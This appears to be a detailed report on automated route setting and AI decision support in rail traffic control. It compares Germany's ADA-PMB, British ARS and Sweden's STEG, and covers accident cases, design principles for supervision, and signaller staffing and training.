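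When trains ran as ADA-PMB suggested, their punctuality improved by an estimated 100 seconds on average. The effect varied widely and was largest at Hanau West and weak at Frankfurt's main station. A gain of that size would be valuable at a junction, but the estimate comes from ordinary operation, where dispatchers chose which advice to take. They may have followed it mostly where it was easy to carry out, or where the trains would have recovered time anyway. DB InfraGO could test this by hiding the advice during randomly chosen hours and comparing the total delay of all trains, including those that had to wait.

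A wider rollout depended on a new nationwide control system, which went live in the summer of 2025 (Soland, 2025, *DB InfraGo completes IT system migration*). That November, Richta expected ADA-PMB to be part of the dispatchers' main screens by December 2026 and to have all its functions, including messages to signallers, by the end of 2027. In March 2026 the Taskforce zuverlässige Bahn (2026), a panel set up by the German transport ministry, included AI assistance for dispatchers among 22 measures for 2026 and 2027.

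In the latest public update, a presentation from May 2026, DB InfraGO listed the start of a gradual rollout as a milestone and expected benefits from 2027. The top of its range for the benefit was more than four times the bottom, so the company was evidently unsure how much the software would help. As of early December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether the move to the main screens happened on time.

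### Points that negotiate with each other

DLR's proposal, autonomous route setting, goes much further. DLR is developing it with the Spanish company Indra in Europe's Rail, the EU's railway research programme. Each set of points would have its own decision-making unit between the traffic management system and the interlocking. Lamm and colleagues argue that such a system could adapt to delays without waiting for a control centre, and that a failure in one place would leave the rest working.

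One of the two examples is a passing loop, a short second track where trains on a single line can pass each other. Each approaching train broadcasts its position, speed and direction. The unit at the loop lets the closer train in first. If the trains are equally close, it applies a priority rule, such as passenger trains before freight. It then requests the routes from the interlocking. At a junction, the units would negotiate by estimating the disadvantages of each order, both locally and for the wider network.

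Local decisions can be safe and still bring traffic to a halt. Suppose a loop has two tracks, and its unit lets in two eastbound trains because they are the closest. The next loop's unit then sends a westbound train onto the single track between the two loops. The interlocking allows all these moves, but the westbound train can't enter the loop because both tracks are full, and the eastbound trains can't leave because it is in their way. One of the trains has to back up. The units can avoid this only if each sends its planned moves to its neighbours before acting, so the system depends heavily on communication, as Lamm and colleagues acknowledge.

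They also overstate the contrast with ARS. They describe ARS as setting a route when the train's position matches the timetable and otherwise referring the conflict to the signaller, but British ARS has settled such conflicts by itself for decades. The negotiation between separate units and their ability to learn would be new.

Lamm, Parrilla Ayuso and Díaz Serrano (2025), in *Autonomous Route Setting (AnRS) conceptual studies*, analysed the loop and the junction on paper. Both cases are hypothetical, although the study's summary mentions an example from "a real-world setting". A prototype in Indra's laboratory, with simulations of real accidents, was planned for the project's last year.

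### Could it have prevented past accidents?

The researchers searched 3,614 European records from 2002 to 2023 for accidents that the system might have prevented. They linked 80 to the operation of the interlocking. Of these, 15 were collisions or near misses, which they generally attributed to human error. They described three as representative.

In Sweden in 2008, a signaller in Boden had just taken over a shift remotely controlling a line near Umeå. His display did not show the trains' true positions. He had allowed a shunting movement to a siding on the line. When a passenger train stopped at a red signal, his screen showed nothing ahead of it, so he gave the driver spoken permission to pass the signal. The driver noticed that the points were set for the siding and braked, while the supervisor of the shunting movement saw the train coming and stopped the movement.

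In Poland in 2019, a signaller sent a locomotive to track 309 instead of 308 and told its driver to ignore a signal that prohibited the move. The driver coupled it to the wrong wagons. A brake test then failed, but the drivers carried on, and the wagons hit the side of the train that the locomotive was meant to help.

In Norway in 2022, a freight train pulled into a loop, but its last wagon was still on the points when a passenger train came through on the other track. The passenger train's driver had to make an emergency stop. This account comes from a first notification rather than a finished investigation.

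In Sweden and Poland, trains passed a stop signal on spoken permission. Autonomous route setting works through the interlocking, so it could not have given that permission or stopped a person from giving it. As at Bad Aibling, the equipment already did not permit the move. In Norway, the missing safeguard was a check that the wagon had cleared the points. A track circuit connected to the interlocking can provide this check without autonomous decisions.

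The proposal includes sensors and a shared record of train positions, which might well have helped in Sweden and Norway. In Poland, the system would have needed to know where the locomotive was supposed to go, but timetables often leave out shunting. Lamm and colleagues conclude that better information, a second check or assistance for the signaller could have prevented the errors. Their cases therefore support software that warns people more than software that replaces them. A fair simulation would have to let the simulated signaller give spoken permission, since removing that option would prevent two of the three incidents by assumption.

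### Dividing the work in other control rooms

AI4REALNET is a European research project on AI for railways, air traffic and power grids. Its partners include the Swiss railway SBB and the grid companies TenneT and RTE. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) sets out three ways to divide the work between people and software.

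Under *AI-assisted full human control*, which includes ADA-PMB, the software gathers and interprets information and may suggest decisions, but only a person carries them out. In *joint decision-making*, the operator and the software can both observe, decide and act, so each needs information about what the other is doing. Under *full AI-based control*, the software carries out complete tasks, which the operator starts and combines without managing the details. If something fails, the operator must be able to take over in smaller steps.

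ARS fits none of these perfectly. It carries out whole tasks by itself, but the signaller works on the same trains and has to keep track of what ARS is doing. It resembles joint decision-making but lacks the two-way communication that Leyli-abadi and colleagues consider necessary.

One worked example is GridOptions, one of the first AI tools in a power-grid control room. When a line is likely to overload within the next 24 hours, it offers the operator several plans. The plans differ in how well they protect the grid and how complicated they are to carry out, and the tool shows the advantages and disadvantages of each. The operator can therefore compare plans instead of only accepting or rejecting a single recommendation. The tool does not yet show how uncertain its forecasts are, and operators cannot enter their own plans for comparison.

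In air traffic, planners can redistribute flights and controllers' duties up to seven days ahead, so they have ample time to review the software's suggestions. Controllers handling aircraft in the air have far less time. Leyli-abadi and colleagues found that rail and air traffic were the most similar of the three industries, but the time available seems to matter at least as much as the industry.

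| System | What the software produces | If nobody responds | When it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridOptions | Several plans to compare | The operator has to find a solution | Up to 24 hours ahead |
| ADA-PMB | One suggestion for each conflict | The existing order stands | Usually 20 to 30 minutes ahead |
| British ARS | A request for a route | The request goes ahead | When the train needs the route |
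| DLR's proposal | An order agreed between local units | The units request the routes | As the trains approach |

The framework is a proposal for designers and contains no experiment, so it can't show which division works best. It also adds a regulatory check on the final decision. Such a check is realistic for a plan made a day ahead, or for approving the software before use, but not for each new plan at a junction.

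### What is human approval worth?

ADA-PMB can issue new advice every minute. Suppose, as an invented example, that a dispatcher needs 30 seconds to find the trains, 30 seconds to judge the suggestion and a minute to telephone the signaller. Three suggestions in five minutes would then take six minutes to handle. Without the telephone call they would take three, which is manageable. But if the easier procedure encourages the railway to act on ten suggestions in five minutes, the dispatcher has only 30 seconds for each, which is enough to find the trains and click but not to judge the suggestion.

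A hurried check can be worse than none. Suppose that 5 of 100 suggestions are bad and would each add ten minutes of delay, while the other 95 would each save two. A dispatcher with enough time rejects four of the bad ones and, by mistake, ten of the good ones. Compared with accepting everything, this changes the total by:

4 × 10 − 10 × 2 = 20 minutes saved

A dispatcher in a hurry still rejects ten good suggestions but catches only one bad one:

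1 × 10 − 10 × 2 = 10 minutes lost

The railway would then have less delay if the dispatcher accepted everything, though the dispatcher would still be responsible for the decisions on paper.

Dispatcher approval is most useful when the dispatcher has information that the software lacks. Nobody can repeat a calculation involving dozens of trains in half a minute, so a dispatcher can't confirm that the suggested order is the best one. But a dispatcher who has just heard that a train has a door fault can reject, within seconds, a plan that depends on that train leaving on time. Approval loses this value if the dispatcher is too busy with the suggestions to take the calls that bring such news.

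Frequent changes of plan are a further problem. Because ADA-PMB accepts any plan within 10 per cent of the limit, two quite different plans can qualify. A dispatcher could accept one and see the other a minute later, although little has changed on the track. The program starts each search from parts of its previous solution, which probably makes such reversals less common, but it does this to save time and does not have to keep the old plan.

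For now, the telephone call and the signaller's manual work slow the process down. If DB InfraGO connects its planning software to the Autopilot for Interlockings, an accepted change could reach the signals without anyone entering it, and the dispatcher's click might be the last human decision. The interlocking would still prevent conflicting routes, so a careless click would usually cause only delay.

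Some checks on the software do not depend on how quickly a person can work. Germany's network regulator examines whether the program ADA-PMB favours Deutsche Bahn's own trains over its competitors'. The regulator can use the program's rules and past results to find a bias too small for a dispatcher to notice in any one suggestion.

### Is a learned system harder to predict than ARS?

Signallers find ARS unpredictable even though it follows fixed rules. Knowing the rules would not be enough to predict ADA-PMB either, because a late train several stations away can change the order of trains at a junction. Software can therefore become harder to predict even if it does not use machine learning.

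ADA-PMB uses machine learning in a limited role. Where the previous plan offers no guidance for a train, a model trained on earlier results predicts a likely speed profile, which the solver uses as a starting point. This improves its performance by up to about 10 per cent. A poor prediction may slow the solver or lead it to a different acceptable plan, but the solver will still reject any plan that breaks the constraints. The team also tried using machine learning to predict whether two trains should swap places, but dropped it because it brought no significant gain.

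Zieger and Richta rejected machine learning as the core of the system because it is hard to explain why a trained model chose a particular solution, or to prove that the solution is the best. DB InfraGO has to treat all train companies equally, so it must be able to justify its choices. Their argument about proof is sound, but "this order has the lowest total delay" also explains little to the dispatcher.

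Deutsche Bahn's second tool, KI Dispo, does learn how to make its decisions. Richta and Deutsch (2024), in *ADA-PMB & KI Dispo*, say it uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, and that it does this in simulated traffic. KI Dispo advises train companies' dispatchers, who don't have to be neutral between competitors. According to Deutsche Bahn's *Artificial intelligence at DB*, AI dispatching on the Stuttgart S-Bahn can make up delays of as much as eight minutes. That figure is a maximum and doesn't measure the average benefit or how well dispatchers can anticipate the advice.

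A trained model that no longer changes can be as consistent as ARS, producing the same order from the same data. Engineers can test it in thousands of simulated situations, and signallers can learn how it usually behaves. But it has no table of weights that would show why it put one train ahead of another, and a small change in the traffic may alter the order in a way nobody expected.

A model that keeps learning in service is a greater problem. Lamm and colleagues describe autonomous systems as learning from experience, but they give two different accounts of the points units. In one, the units decide from "learned patterns"; in the other, they decide partly from predefined rules. Lamm and colleagues also want thorough simulation tests before the system goes into use. If the units kept learning afterwards, the test results and the signallers' experience would apply to an earlier version.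 The railway could avoid this by freezing each version, testing it and telling signallers what had changed, but the system would then adapt only when engineers released an update.

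## How should the automation be designed for supervision?

Signallers can supervise software only if they can see what it is about to do and change it in time. Both are difficult with British ARS, so Balfe recommended showing its intentions and giving signallers better ways to steer it, but did not test these changes. Swedish researchers went further and had signallers edit the plan that the software carries out, an approach that has been tried in daily service. A third option is to make the software simpler.

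### Twelve principles

Balfe's thesis sets out 12 principles for designing automation, some of which are easy to confuse. Automation is reliable if it works consistently, and competent if it makes the right decision from the data it has. Software that puts the wrong train first every time is reliable but not competent. "Visible" refers to information about the trains, such as how late they are, while "observable" refers to information about the software, such as which route it will set next.

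| Principle | Fault in ARS | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | None found | Keep the present standard |
| Competent | Puts late trains in a poor order | Use simpler decision rules, and automate more of the communication instead |
| Visible | Delays appear on a separate system | Show them on the main signalling screens |
| Observable | No constant display of intentions | Show what ARS has worked out and what it will do |
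| Understandable | Some decisions make no sense to signallers even afterwards | Give better feedback, or simplify the rules |
| Directable | Signallers have to steer it with reminders | Add controls made for the purpose |
| Robust | Needs restraining during disruption | Let signallers set a temporary path for the affected trains |
| Error resistant | Missing timetable codes stop it from routing a train | Detect the gaps and alert planners or signallers |
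| Error tolerant | Little protection against delay from a wrong route | Show the delay that each option would cause |

The other three principles are that signallers should stay in charge of the automation (accountable), and that the system should help them plan ahead (proactive control) and keep their skills from fading (skill degradation).

The simplest new control would be an inhibitor, a separate tool for holding trains back, so that signallers used reminders only for safety. Balfe also wanted signallers to be able to raise a train's priority, or stop ARS from changing a decision at its next check.

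During a disruption, the signaller would set a path around the blockage once and apply it to every train that needed it. This should be more useful than the existing contingency plans, which are too rigid to match real events. Golightly and Dadashi, in *How do principles for human-centred automation apply to Disruption Management Decision Support?*, draw on research on emergency services to warn that tools used only in emergencies tend to be unfamiliar when they are needed. Signallers should therefore have a reason to use the path tool on ordinary days too, perhaps to move a train to another platform.

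The principles can conflict. If ARS took account of more factors, it might make better decisions but become harder to understand. Balfe cites two aviation researchers, Billings and Woods, who argued that designers should prefer automation people can understand and predict, even if it is less powerful. This is good advice where a person has to catch the software's mistakes, but it is less clearly good where traffic is too heavy for a person to make the decisions.

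### Do the principles come from railway evidence?

All 12 principles came from general research on automation, much of it about aircraft and laboratory tasks. Balfe collected the recommendations in that literature, reduced them to 12 and had human factors specialists check them. Golightly and Dadashi, who list ten and leave out the two about errors, describe the principles as emerging from the studies of ARS. In the thesis, however, Balfe used the principles as a checklist for sorting the faults of ARS and proposing remedies, rather than deriving them from those faults.

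The railway evidence is strongest for making automation observable, understandable and directable. Signallers complained repeatedly that they could not predict ARS, those who intervened least felt they understood it best, and signallers in the simulator used far more reminders with ARS than without it. The evidence is mixed for making automation competent and robust, because signallers criticised how ARS handles disruption but still had the lowest workload with it after a platform closed.

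The two principles about errors depend mainly on general research. Balfe thought ARS needed little extra protection because the interlocking already blocks unsafe routes. That is true of the routes ARS requests, but the collision at Bad Aibling happened after a signaller had bypassed this protection. Balfe found no evidence of fading skills among signallers and included the principle about skills as a precaution for more capable software.

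The strongest railway evidence shows that signallers struggle to predict what ARS will do, but it does not show that a new display would help them. Balfe reports that Network Rail included a requirement for greater insight into automation's actions in a new specification, and that DeltaRail, which developed ARS, adopted "observable" and "directable" as guides for future versions. The industry took the advice seriously, but these steps are not evidence that signallers worked better as a result.

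Golightly and Dadashi also compare Balfe's principles with ten challenges that Klein and colleagues published in 2004 for making automation a "team player". The principles mostly concern what people need to know about the software, and Klein's list adds that the software needs information about what people intend. ARS has none, so it responds in the same way to a reminder that protects a maintenance crew and one that holds back a stopping train. A separate inhibitor would supply some of this information, since ARS could treat a train held by an inhibitor as one that will move soon.

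### A display of the next routes

Suppose ARS displayed its planned actions at the junction from the earlier example, where it sends express A ahead of stopping train B because this causes three minutes of delay instead of six. Suppose also that, to keep running on green signals, B would need its route set at 10:03 and A at 10:04.

At 10:00, the display would show A first and B second beside the junction on the main screen. It would also show when ARS will request A's route, the three minutes B will lose, and the six-minute delay the other order would cause. For this, engineers would have to make ARS calculate the order earlier and keep it.

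The signaller knows about B's tight turnround, which raises the real cost of sending A first to 11 minutes, and could change the order like this:

1. The signaller clicks on the junction and chooses "B first".
2. The display shows that A will now lose six minutes.
3. The signaller confirms, and ARS locks the new order.
4. At 10:03, ARS requests B's route, which the interlocking checks as usual. A's route follows once B is clear.

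If the signaller decides by 10:03, neither train has to brake because of a late decision. Between 10:03 and 10:04 the change is still possible, but B may already be slowing down. After 10:04, A has its route, and the signaller would have to cancel it to make the change. The display should therefore show the deadline as well as the order.

A lock also needs a way to end. If B broke down before the junction, ARS would keep A waiting because of a decision that no longer made sense. The display could alert the signaller if B had not moved by a certain time. Removing the lock automatically would be riskier, because the signaller might be relying on it.

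### How far ahead should it look?

Balfe asked for information far enough in advance for signallers to intervene, but gave no figure. A rough minimum is:

warning time = time until the signaller looks + time to judge + time to act

Suppose the signaller looks at the junction every 30 seconds and needs 20 seconds to judge the order of the trains. In Balfe's observations, an intervention with the trackerball took eight seconds on average. The signaller would then need at least 58 seconds of warning. If a telephone call keeps the signaller from looking for two minutes, this rises to 148 seconds, or about two and a half minutes. Three minutes of warning would cover both cases, but not a five-minute absence from the desk.

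A longer warning is less dependable. Every minute that A loses on its way to the junction adds a minute to B's wait if A goes first, and takes a minute off A's delay if B goes first. The three-minute advantage of sending A first therefore disappears once A is a minute and a half later than expected. An express could easily lose that much time in ten minutes, but is less likely to in three. The display could show this margin so the signaller would know which decisions were likely to change.

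Without an indication of this kind, a longer forecast might change as often as the answers on the existing query screen, and signallers would probably learn to ignore it too.

### More information, better judgment?

A display that listed every route would be almost useless on a busy workstation. In the simulator experiment, ARS saved signallers from setting 223 routes each half-hour. If ARS set that many itself, the display would add an entry about every eight seconds. Balfe wanted more information on the main screens but warned against cluttering them.

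Designers could limit the display to decisions where two trains conflict. They could also mark any train whose path differs from its usual one, since a timetable change that ARS has followed correctly may still surprise a signaller. But any filter hides some information, so if an error in the timetable data creates no conflict, ARS may send a train the wrong way without the display showing it.

Explanations can also make people trust a decision without helping them judge it. "Three minutes against six", given as the reason to send A first, is accurate for the data ARS has but leaves out B's turnround. A signaller who knows about the turnround can reject the decision, but one who does not may accept it more readily because of the explanation. It would help if the display also listed what the calculation left out, such as turnrounds.

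Balfe expected better feedback to reduce unnecessary interventions, but it could also reduce necessary ones, so a fall in the total would not prove that the feedback worked. Researchers would need to show signallers a mixture of good and bad decisions by the automation, with and without explanations, and count how often they rejected each kind. Good explanations would lead signallers to reject more of the bad decisions without rejecting more of the good ones.

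Balfe cites earlier research linking feedback to people's use of automation, but notes that the systems studied were fairly simple. It was still unclear how much of a complex calculation an operator needs to understand. Power grid researchers have the same problem, and *Being in Control*, a Swedish thesis on grid control rooms, calls for an investigation into how transparent automated systems are.

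### Control by re-planning

The Swedish approach avoids the need to explain the software's choice of order, because the signaller makes that choice. Researchers at Uppsala University began studying train control in 1996 for the national rail administration. Wikström, Kauppi and colleagues (2004), in *Train Traffic Control By Re-planning In Real-time*, criticised existing systems for concentrating on the control of equipment. Signallers often had to consult many separate systems to understand the traffic. (Swedish sources call them traffic controllers or train dispatchers, but they do a signaller's job.)

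In *STRATEG, A New Concept for Future Train Traffic Control*, Sandblad, Andersson and colleagues describe an approach they call control by re-planning, in which signallers keep an up-to-date plan instead of reacting to problems one by one. The signaller's main goal is to ensure that a valid traffic plan always exists, and software carries out the plan.

The plan is a graph with time on one axis and distance along the railway on the other. Each train is drawn as a line that slopes while the train is moving and runs parallel to the time axis while it is stopped. If two lines cross between stations on a single track, there is a conflict, because the trains would meet where they can't pass.

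Suppose two stations are 20 minutes apart on a single track. One train leaves the western station at 10:00, and another is due to leave the eastern station at 10:10. Their lines on the graph cross at 10:15, between the stations. The signaller drags the second train's line so that it leaves after the first has arrived at 10:20. The software works out the effects on the other trains and shows any new conflicts, which the signaller resolves in the same way. When the time comes, the software sets the routes in the order on the graph.

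If the first train then loses another ten minutes, the software shows the new conflict but does not choose a different order, so the signaller has to edit the plan again. This makes the automation easy to predict, but the signaller has to keep up with every significant delay. The routing program in Germany's interlockings is similar in this respect.

### From prototype to daily service

The first tests of a prototype took place in-house, away from live traffic. In *Designing a Graphical User Interface for Train Traffic Control*, Wikström, Kauppi and colleagues (2006) reported promising results but thought the prototype needed a fuller evaluation. The rail administration then paid for an operational version, called STEG, at its control centre in Norrköping.

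STEG went into service in April 2008 on part of the main line from Stockholm to southern Sweden, which has both single and double track. According to Uppsala University's *STEG*, the developers evaluated it in May and made some changes, then began a second test period in September and evaluated it again at the end of the year. It then stayed in operation at Norrköping.

Isaksson-Lutteman, Kauppi and colleagues (2009), in *Operative tests of a new system for train traffic control*, reported that signallers accepted STEG well in a six-month test. *The GMOC Model Supporting Development of Systems for Human Control*, a thesis that used STEG as a case, found that a better view of the traffic improved signallers' understanding and made their plans more precise. These results are encouraging because they come from real traffic, but people who had helped to develop STEG also evaluated it, and user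 satisfaction does not necessarily make trains more punctual.

### The collision near Piteå

STEG later replaced the paper graph at the control centre in Boden, in northern Sweden. On 21 September 2016, two freight trains from the centre's area collided on the single track between Arnemark and Piteå. Nobody was seriously hurt. Hogberg (2022) describes the accident for the Swedish Accident Investigation Authority in *Risk management of Operators Interpretation of Information from New Technology*.

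Train 9207 was due to wait at Arnemark while train 6032 came the other way. Since 9207 was early, the signaller changed the plan to send it on to Piteå first. A technical fault then delayed it. When the driver of 6032 called to prepare for departure, the signaller's screen showed the track ahead as occupied. He decided that a track circuit had failed and that 9207 had already arrived, so he let 6032 pass the signals at danger while 9207 was still on its way.

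The signaller had checked two records. One was a paper form naming two drivers who had arrived at Piteå. He took one of them for the driver of 9207, but both had come on earlier trains. The other was the part of the STEG graph that showed the past. He had altered the entries for 9207 earlier, while working on his plan, and the graph could now be read as showing that the train had reached Piteå. He could not use the main screen to check whether it had arrived, because the screen did not cover all of Piteå station.

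STEG allowed this because it did not check whether changes were plausible. A signaller could move a train back in time even after the system had recorded it passing through a station. This is a serious design fault in a tool that is also the record of what happened. The software should let signallers edit future times freely, but it should protect past events and clearly mark any corrections to them.

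The railway was also using only the planning part of the Swedish idea. STEG had a module for carrying out the plan automatically, but it was not reliable enough for regular use and the signaller did not use it that day, so he had to edit the graph and then set the routes on another system. In the hour before the collision, he had scrolled so far ahead on the graph that he could see little of what was happening at the time. Hogberg suggests that this focus on planning may have taken attention away from monitoring. The researchers behind STEG had stressed that planning ahead works best when the software executes the plan.

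STEG was only part of the cause. Hogberg found that the signaller gave more weight to the paper form than to either computer system. But the accident also shows a weakness in STEG's design and testing. The railway had consulted only experienced signallers, who knew from years of using paper graphs what the lines meant. The signaller at Boden had limited experience, and nobody had checked how new signallers would interpret the screen or which system they would believe if two disagreed.

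### Why Sweden's signallers went back to paper

By 2020, Trafikverket, the Swedish transport administration, had decided to introduce STEG at all its control centres under the name Digital graf. That autumn it tested a link that sent drivers changes to the signaller's plan and advice on speed. Angel (2020) reports in *Operativt beslutsstöd i realtid* that signallers and drivers made fewer and shorter calls.

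Signallers had feared that the extra information would add to their mental load. Angel found no such effect, and concluded that workload fell because there were fewer calls. This is some evidence that more information doesn't always mean more work. But the test covered two single-track lines where signallers seldom had to change the plan, and there were too few trains for a statistical measurement.

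The project also found that signallers fairly often returned to the paper graph during disruption. They had warned beforehand that heavy re-planning would take more effort on screen than on paper. If this was why they returned to paper, Digital graf, like ARS, helped less when there was more to do. Changes took several minutes to reach the driver, which is too slow for a conflict at the next station.

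In a later, undated guide, Trafikverket states that it has no system in operational use for updating the live traffic plan, and so no digital graph to supply such plans to drivers. The guide does not rule out a return. Scale may have been part of the difficulty. Transrail Sweden, a supplier of driver-advice software, described STEG as a prototype for a national system and said the prototype was not built for large-scale use and could not handle big-city regions.

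This matters for Britain, where Balfe recommended similar graphs. More than 80 per cent of the Swedish network is single line, according to a description Balfe cites. A graph suits a single line because each train has one path and the main decision is where trains should pass. At a large junction, trains spread over several lines and platforms, so the signaller would need several graphs or a second display. Balfe also notes that the Netherlands had successfully introduced control by changing the plan, so the idea is not limited to quiet railways.

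Few railways publish their experience with systems like these, which limits what others can learn from them. BTH's *Blixten 2*, a Swedish project on traffic-planning software, found that the systems on the market were designed for particular settings and that reports of how they worked in practice were rare.

### Would simpler automation be enough?

In the simulator experiment by Balfe and colleagues, auto-routes gave signallers much of the benefit of ARS with less cost and complexity. They also need no table of weights, and signallers keep making the decisions they would have to make if the automation failed.

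But auto-routes work well only where most trains go the same way. A single train that turns off takes three actions, including switching the auto-route back on afterwards, compared with one for each train under manual control. Suppose 30 trains an hour pass a junction:

| Trains that turn off | Actions with auto-routes | Actions under manual control |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 30 |
| 10 | 30 | 30 |
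| 15 | 45 | 30 |

If more than a third of the trains at a junction diverge, one at a time, the auto-route creates more work than it saves. Each diverging train also gives the signaller a chance to forget something. The signaller would do better to leave the auto-route off at that junction.

Designers could also keep ARS but remove its comparison of delays. Balfe suggested setting routes in timetable order, or first come, first served. The software would still look up each train's path, so a train turning off at a junction would need no action from the signaller. In timetable order, a punctual train could wait 20 minutes for a late one unless the signaller stepped in. First come, first served would let the punctual train go, but might put a slow train in front of an express. Signallers can predict these mistakes because the rules are simple.

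Signallers need time to correct the poor decisions that simple rules make. Suppose a workstation has ten junctions, and during disruption each needs a decision every five minutes. If a decision takes 20 seconds, the signaller spends 40 minutes of every hour on them, before answering any calls. With three junctions, the total is only 12 minutes. Simple rules are therefore a reasonable choice for a small or quiet area, but in dense traffic they could leave the signaller with too many decisions.

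Nobody has tested this directly on British ARS. Balfe's experiment compared full ARS with auto-routes because it was technically too difficult to vary how sophisticated ARS was. A signaller at the centre where ARS follows only the timetable found it very predictable, which is a hint, but only one person's opinion.

Balfe proposed letting signallers switch ARS between comparing delays, following timetable order and taking trains as they arrive. The rule could vary within a workstation, so signallers could have ARS compare delays at a busy junction and use a simple rule where they wanted to make the decisions themselves. The screen would have to show which rule applied at each junction, because a signaller who had forgotten a rule change would expect the wrong train to go first.

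## Which staffing, training and oversight arrangements are recommended?

The number of decisions a signaller can handle depends on the size of the area and the help available, as well as on the software. The main recommendations are to have enough staff to handle disruption, to let signallers practise the tasks that automation leaves to them, and to check the automation in ways that do not rely on someone watching it. Most of this advice comes from accident investigations and expert judgment, with little experimental evidence. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI, but that requirement does not apply directly to railways.

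### How Network Rail sizes a control area

Network Rail assesses signallers' workload with a toolkit of several methods because, as Lowe and Pickup (2008) explain in *Network rail signaller's workload toolkit*, workload has several dimensions that need more than one kind of measurement. The toolkit includes the Integrated Workload Scale (IWS) from the simulator experiment and the Operational Demand Evaluation Checklist (ODEC), in which an assessor quantifies the features of a workstation that create work, such as its traffic and level crossings. Because ODEC describes the workstation rather than the person, two signallers at workstations with the same ODEC profile may give very different IWS ratings.

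According to the University of Nottingham's *Advances and Applications in Rail Human Factors*, researchers developed and validated ODEC in 45 signal boxes and centres and the IWS in 30. Network Rail then used the university's tools in all of its roughly 180 resignalling and re-control projects between 2007 and 2013. The university wrote this account to demonstrate the impact of its research, and wide use does not show that the tools' predictions were right. One purpose of the work was to cut costs by giving each operator a larger area to control.

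RAIB's *Class investigation into factors affecting safety-critical human performance in signalling operations* (2020) warns that planners may underestimate the demand on signallers. Signallers' own ratings capture some of their mental effort, but only at workstations that already exist. For a new workstation, planners have to use task-modelling methods, which are poor at predicting how much thinking and monitoring the job will need. This weakness matters most with ARS, which takes away route setting, the part of the job that is easiest to count.

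*Making the Invisible Visible*, by Wright and Lee, describes a newer tool that calculates the complexity of a signaller's task from the timetable. It predicted that a new timetable would make the task at one panel 353 per cent more complex. The signallers had already warned about the timetable but could not prove their point. The railway provided an extra person at the panel, and workload stayed manageable. This is a single case, and nobody knows how the signallers would have coped without the extra person.

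Delamere, Lumby and colleagues (2016) write in *D-MOD Dynamic Modelling of Operator Demand* that existing tools are mostly manual, slow and dependent on an expert's skill. They built a proof of concept that estimates demand inside a signalling simulator, so planners could test a workstation before it opens.

Workload can also grow through changes too small to trigger a new assessment. Before a near miss at Dock Lane level crossing in 2016, Network Rail had added telephones to several crossings, and each addition brought the signaller a few more calls. Network Rail's *National Operating Procedure (NOP) 3.37* (2019) now gives local managers a standard way to assess workload when demand changes. RAIB reports that they must assess workload regularly at every location.

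### Planning for the worst hour

An average can hide the hours that matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a workstation creates 25 minutes of work an hour for 22 hours of the day, and 90 minutes an hour during a two-hour disruption. The average is:

(22 × 25 + 2 × 90) / 24 ≈ 30 minutes an hour

For two hours, the signaller already has 50% more work than one person can do. A planner who saw only the overall figure might miss this and conclude that the signaller is free half the time and could take on a larger area.

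RAIB found that high workload can harm signallers' decisions and communication, particularly when it rises suddenly after a quiet period. ARS can make these increases sharper, as it did in the simulator experiment.

A second signaller at every workstation would have little to do for most of the day, so it is cheaper to share one between several workstations. The shared signaller needs to be nearby because a backlog can build up quickly. In the example, 90 minutes of work arrive each hour and the signaller on duty completes 60, so someone who took 40 minutes to travel in from home would find a backlog of 20 minutes and would also need time to understand the situation. Sharing works badly if several workstations need help at once.

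At some centres, a second signaller operates the level crossings from a separate desk. Signallers told RAIB that this reduces the workload at the main panel but gives them less control and means they must coordinate more with each other. Network Rail adapted ODEC in 2010 to decide where a supervisor is necessary.

Limiting tasks is another way to prevent overload. At many locations, each signaller may manage only one line blockage at a time. A line blockage closes a line to trains to protect a group of track workers. Most of the work is in setting up and ending the blockage, so five short blockages in a row can be much harder than one long one, even though both stay within the limit.

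Network Rail and RAIB disagree about who should manage workload. Network Rail has relied partly on selecting people who can cope with pressure and training them to manage their own attention. RAIB argues that workload depends mainly on the task, which signallers do not control, so the organisation should change the work. In its *Operations challenge statement* (2019), Network Rail acknowledged that larger areas and additional systems were increasing workload, but proposed more automation and integration as the remedy. That could help if the new systems replace old ones, but not if they give signallers more to watch.

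### What should signallers practise?

| Arrangement | Main evidence | Mostly expert judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing for disruption | Simulator ratings and investigations of incidents | No |
| Simulator practice in manual control | Research on fading skills in other industries | Partly |
| Training in how ARS decides | A small study in which signallers who intervened less felt they understood ARS better | Partly |
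| Thorough handovers | Process operators who arrived early to learn the state of the plant | Yes |
| Breaks that take account of workload | General guidance on fatigue | Yes |
| A second person on call | One case of a permanent extra person at a panel | Yes |

In 2009, after a derailment at East Somerset Junction, RAIB recommended that Network Rail use simulation more to keep signallers competent in rare situations. By 2020, some of the larger centres had simulators, but RAIB found that some were used only to train new signallers and those on development plans, and it again recommended greater use. Neither recommendation gives a tested figure for how often an experienced signaller should practise.

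Route setting should be only part of this practice, because many serious mistakes happen in work that ARS leaves to people. Of 333 incidents that RAIB classified, 178 involved line blockages and only 31 were irregular train movements, such as a train on a dangerous wrong route. These are not shares of all railway incidents, because RAIB chose categories in which safety depends heavily on signallers. A useful exercise might stop ARS without warning while a track worker is on the telephone asking for protection.

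Experienced signallers also know things that no manual contains. RAIB cites Network Rail research suggesting that documents supply only about half of what they know. When RAIB classified the causes given in 39 investigation reports, a lack of such knowledge came up most often (18 mentions), ahead of equipment (15) and workload (14). RAIB added this category to the industry's standard list and did the coding itself, so the exact ranking depends on its judgment. RAIB recommended research into what experienced signallers know, followed by training such as mentoring and simulated scenarios.

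Signallers have to learn how automatic route setting (ARS) behaves at each workstation. A trainer could replay real conflicts, ask signallers which train ARS will send first, and then explain any decisions they did not expect. Their answers would also give Network Rail a measure of how well they understand the software, which Balfe's questionnaire did not provide.

Much of the training falls to local operations managers, who may not have time for it. An internal Network Rail report estimated that an average manager's basic duties would take 68 hours a week, and 44 per cent of these managers left the role within 14 months. Many of those who assessed signallers lacked the required qualification. Managers at short-staffed locations also have a reason to pass doubtful candidates, because they need people to fill shifts. In 2018, however, Office of Rail and Road inspectors found that competence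 management was largely effective on four routes. RAIB's recommendation to give managers more time, training and status still seems sensible, because its other training proposals depend on these managers.

### Handovers and breaks

Signallers have more to tell each other at the end of a shift when they work with ARS. A good handover would cover any trains or sub-areas that ARS is not controlling, any promises made by telephone, and the purpose of each reminder, since reminders all look alike. This advice follows from how ARS works, and no trial has established how long such a handover should take.

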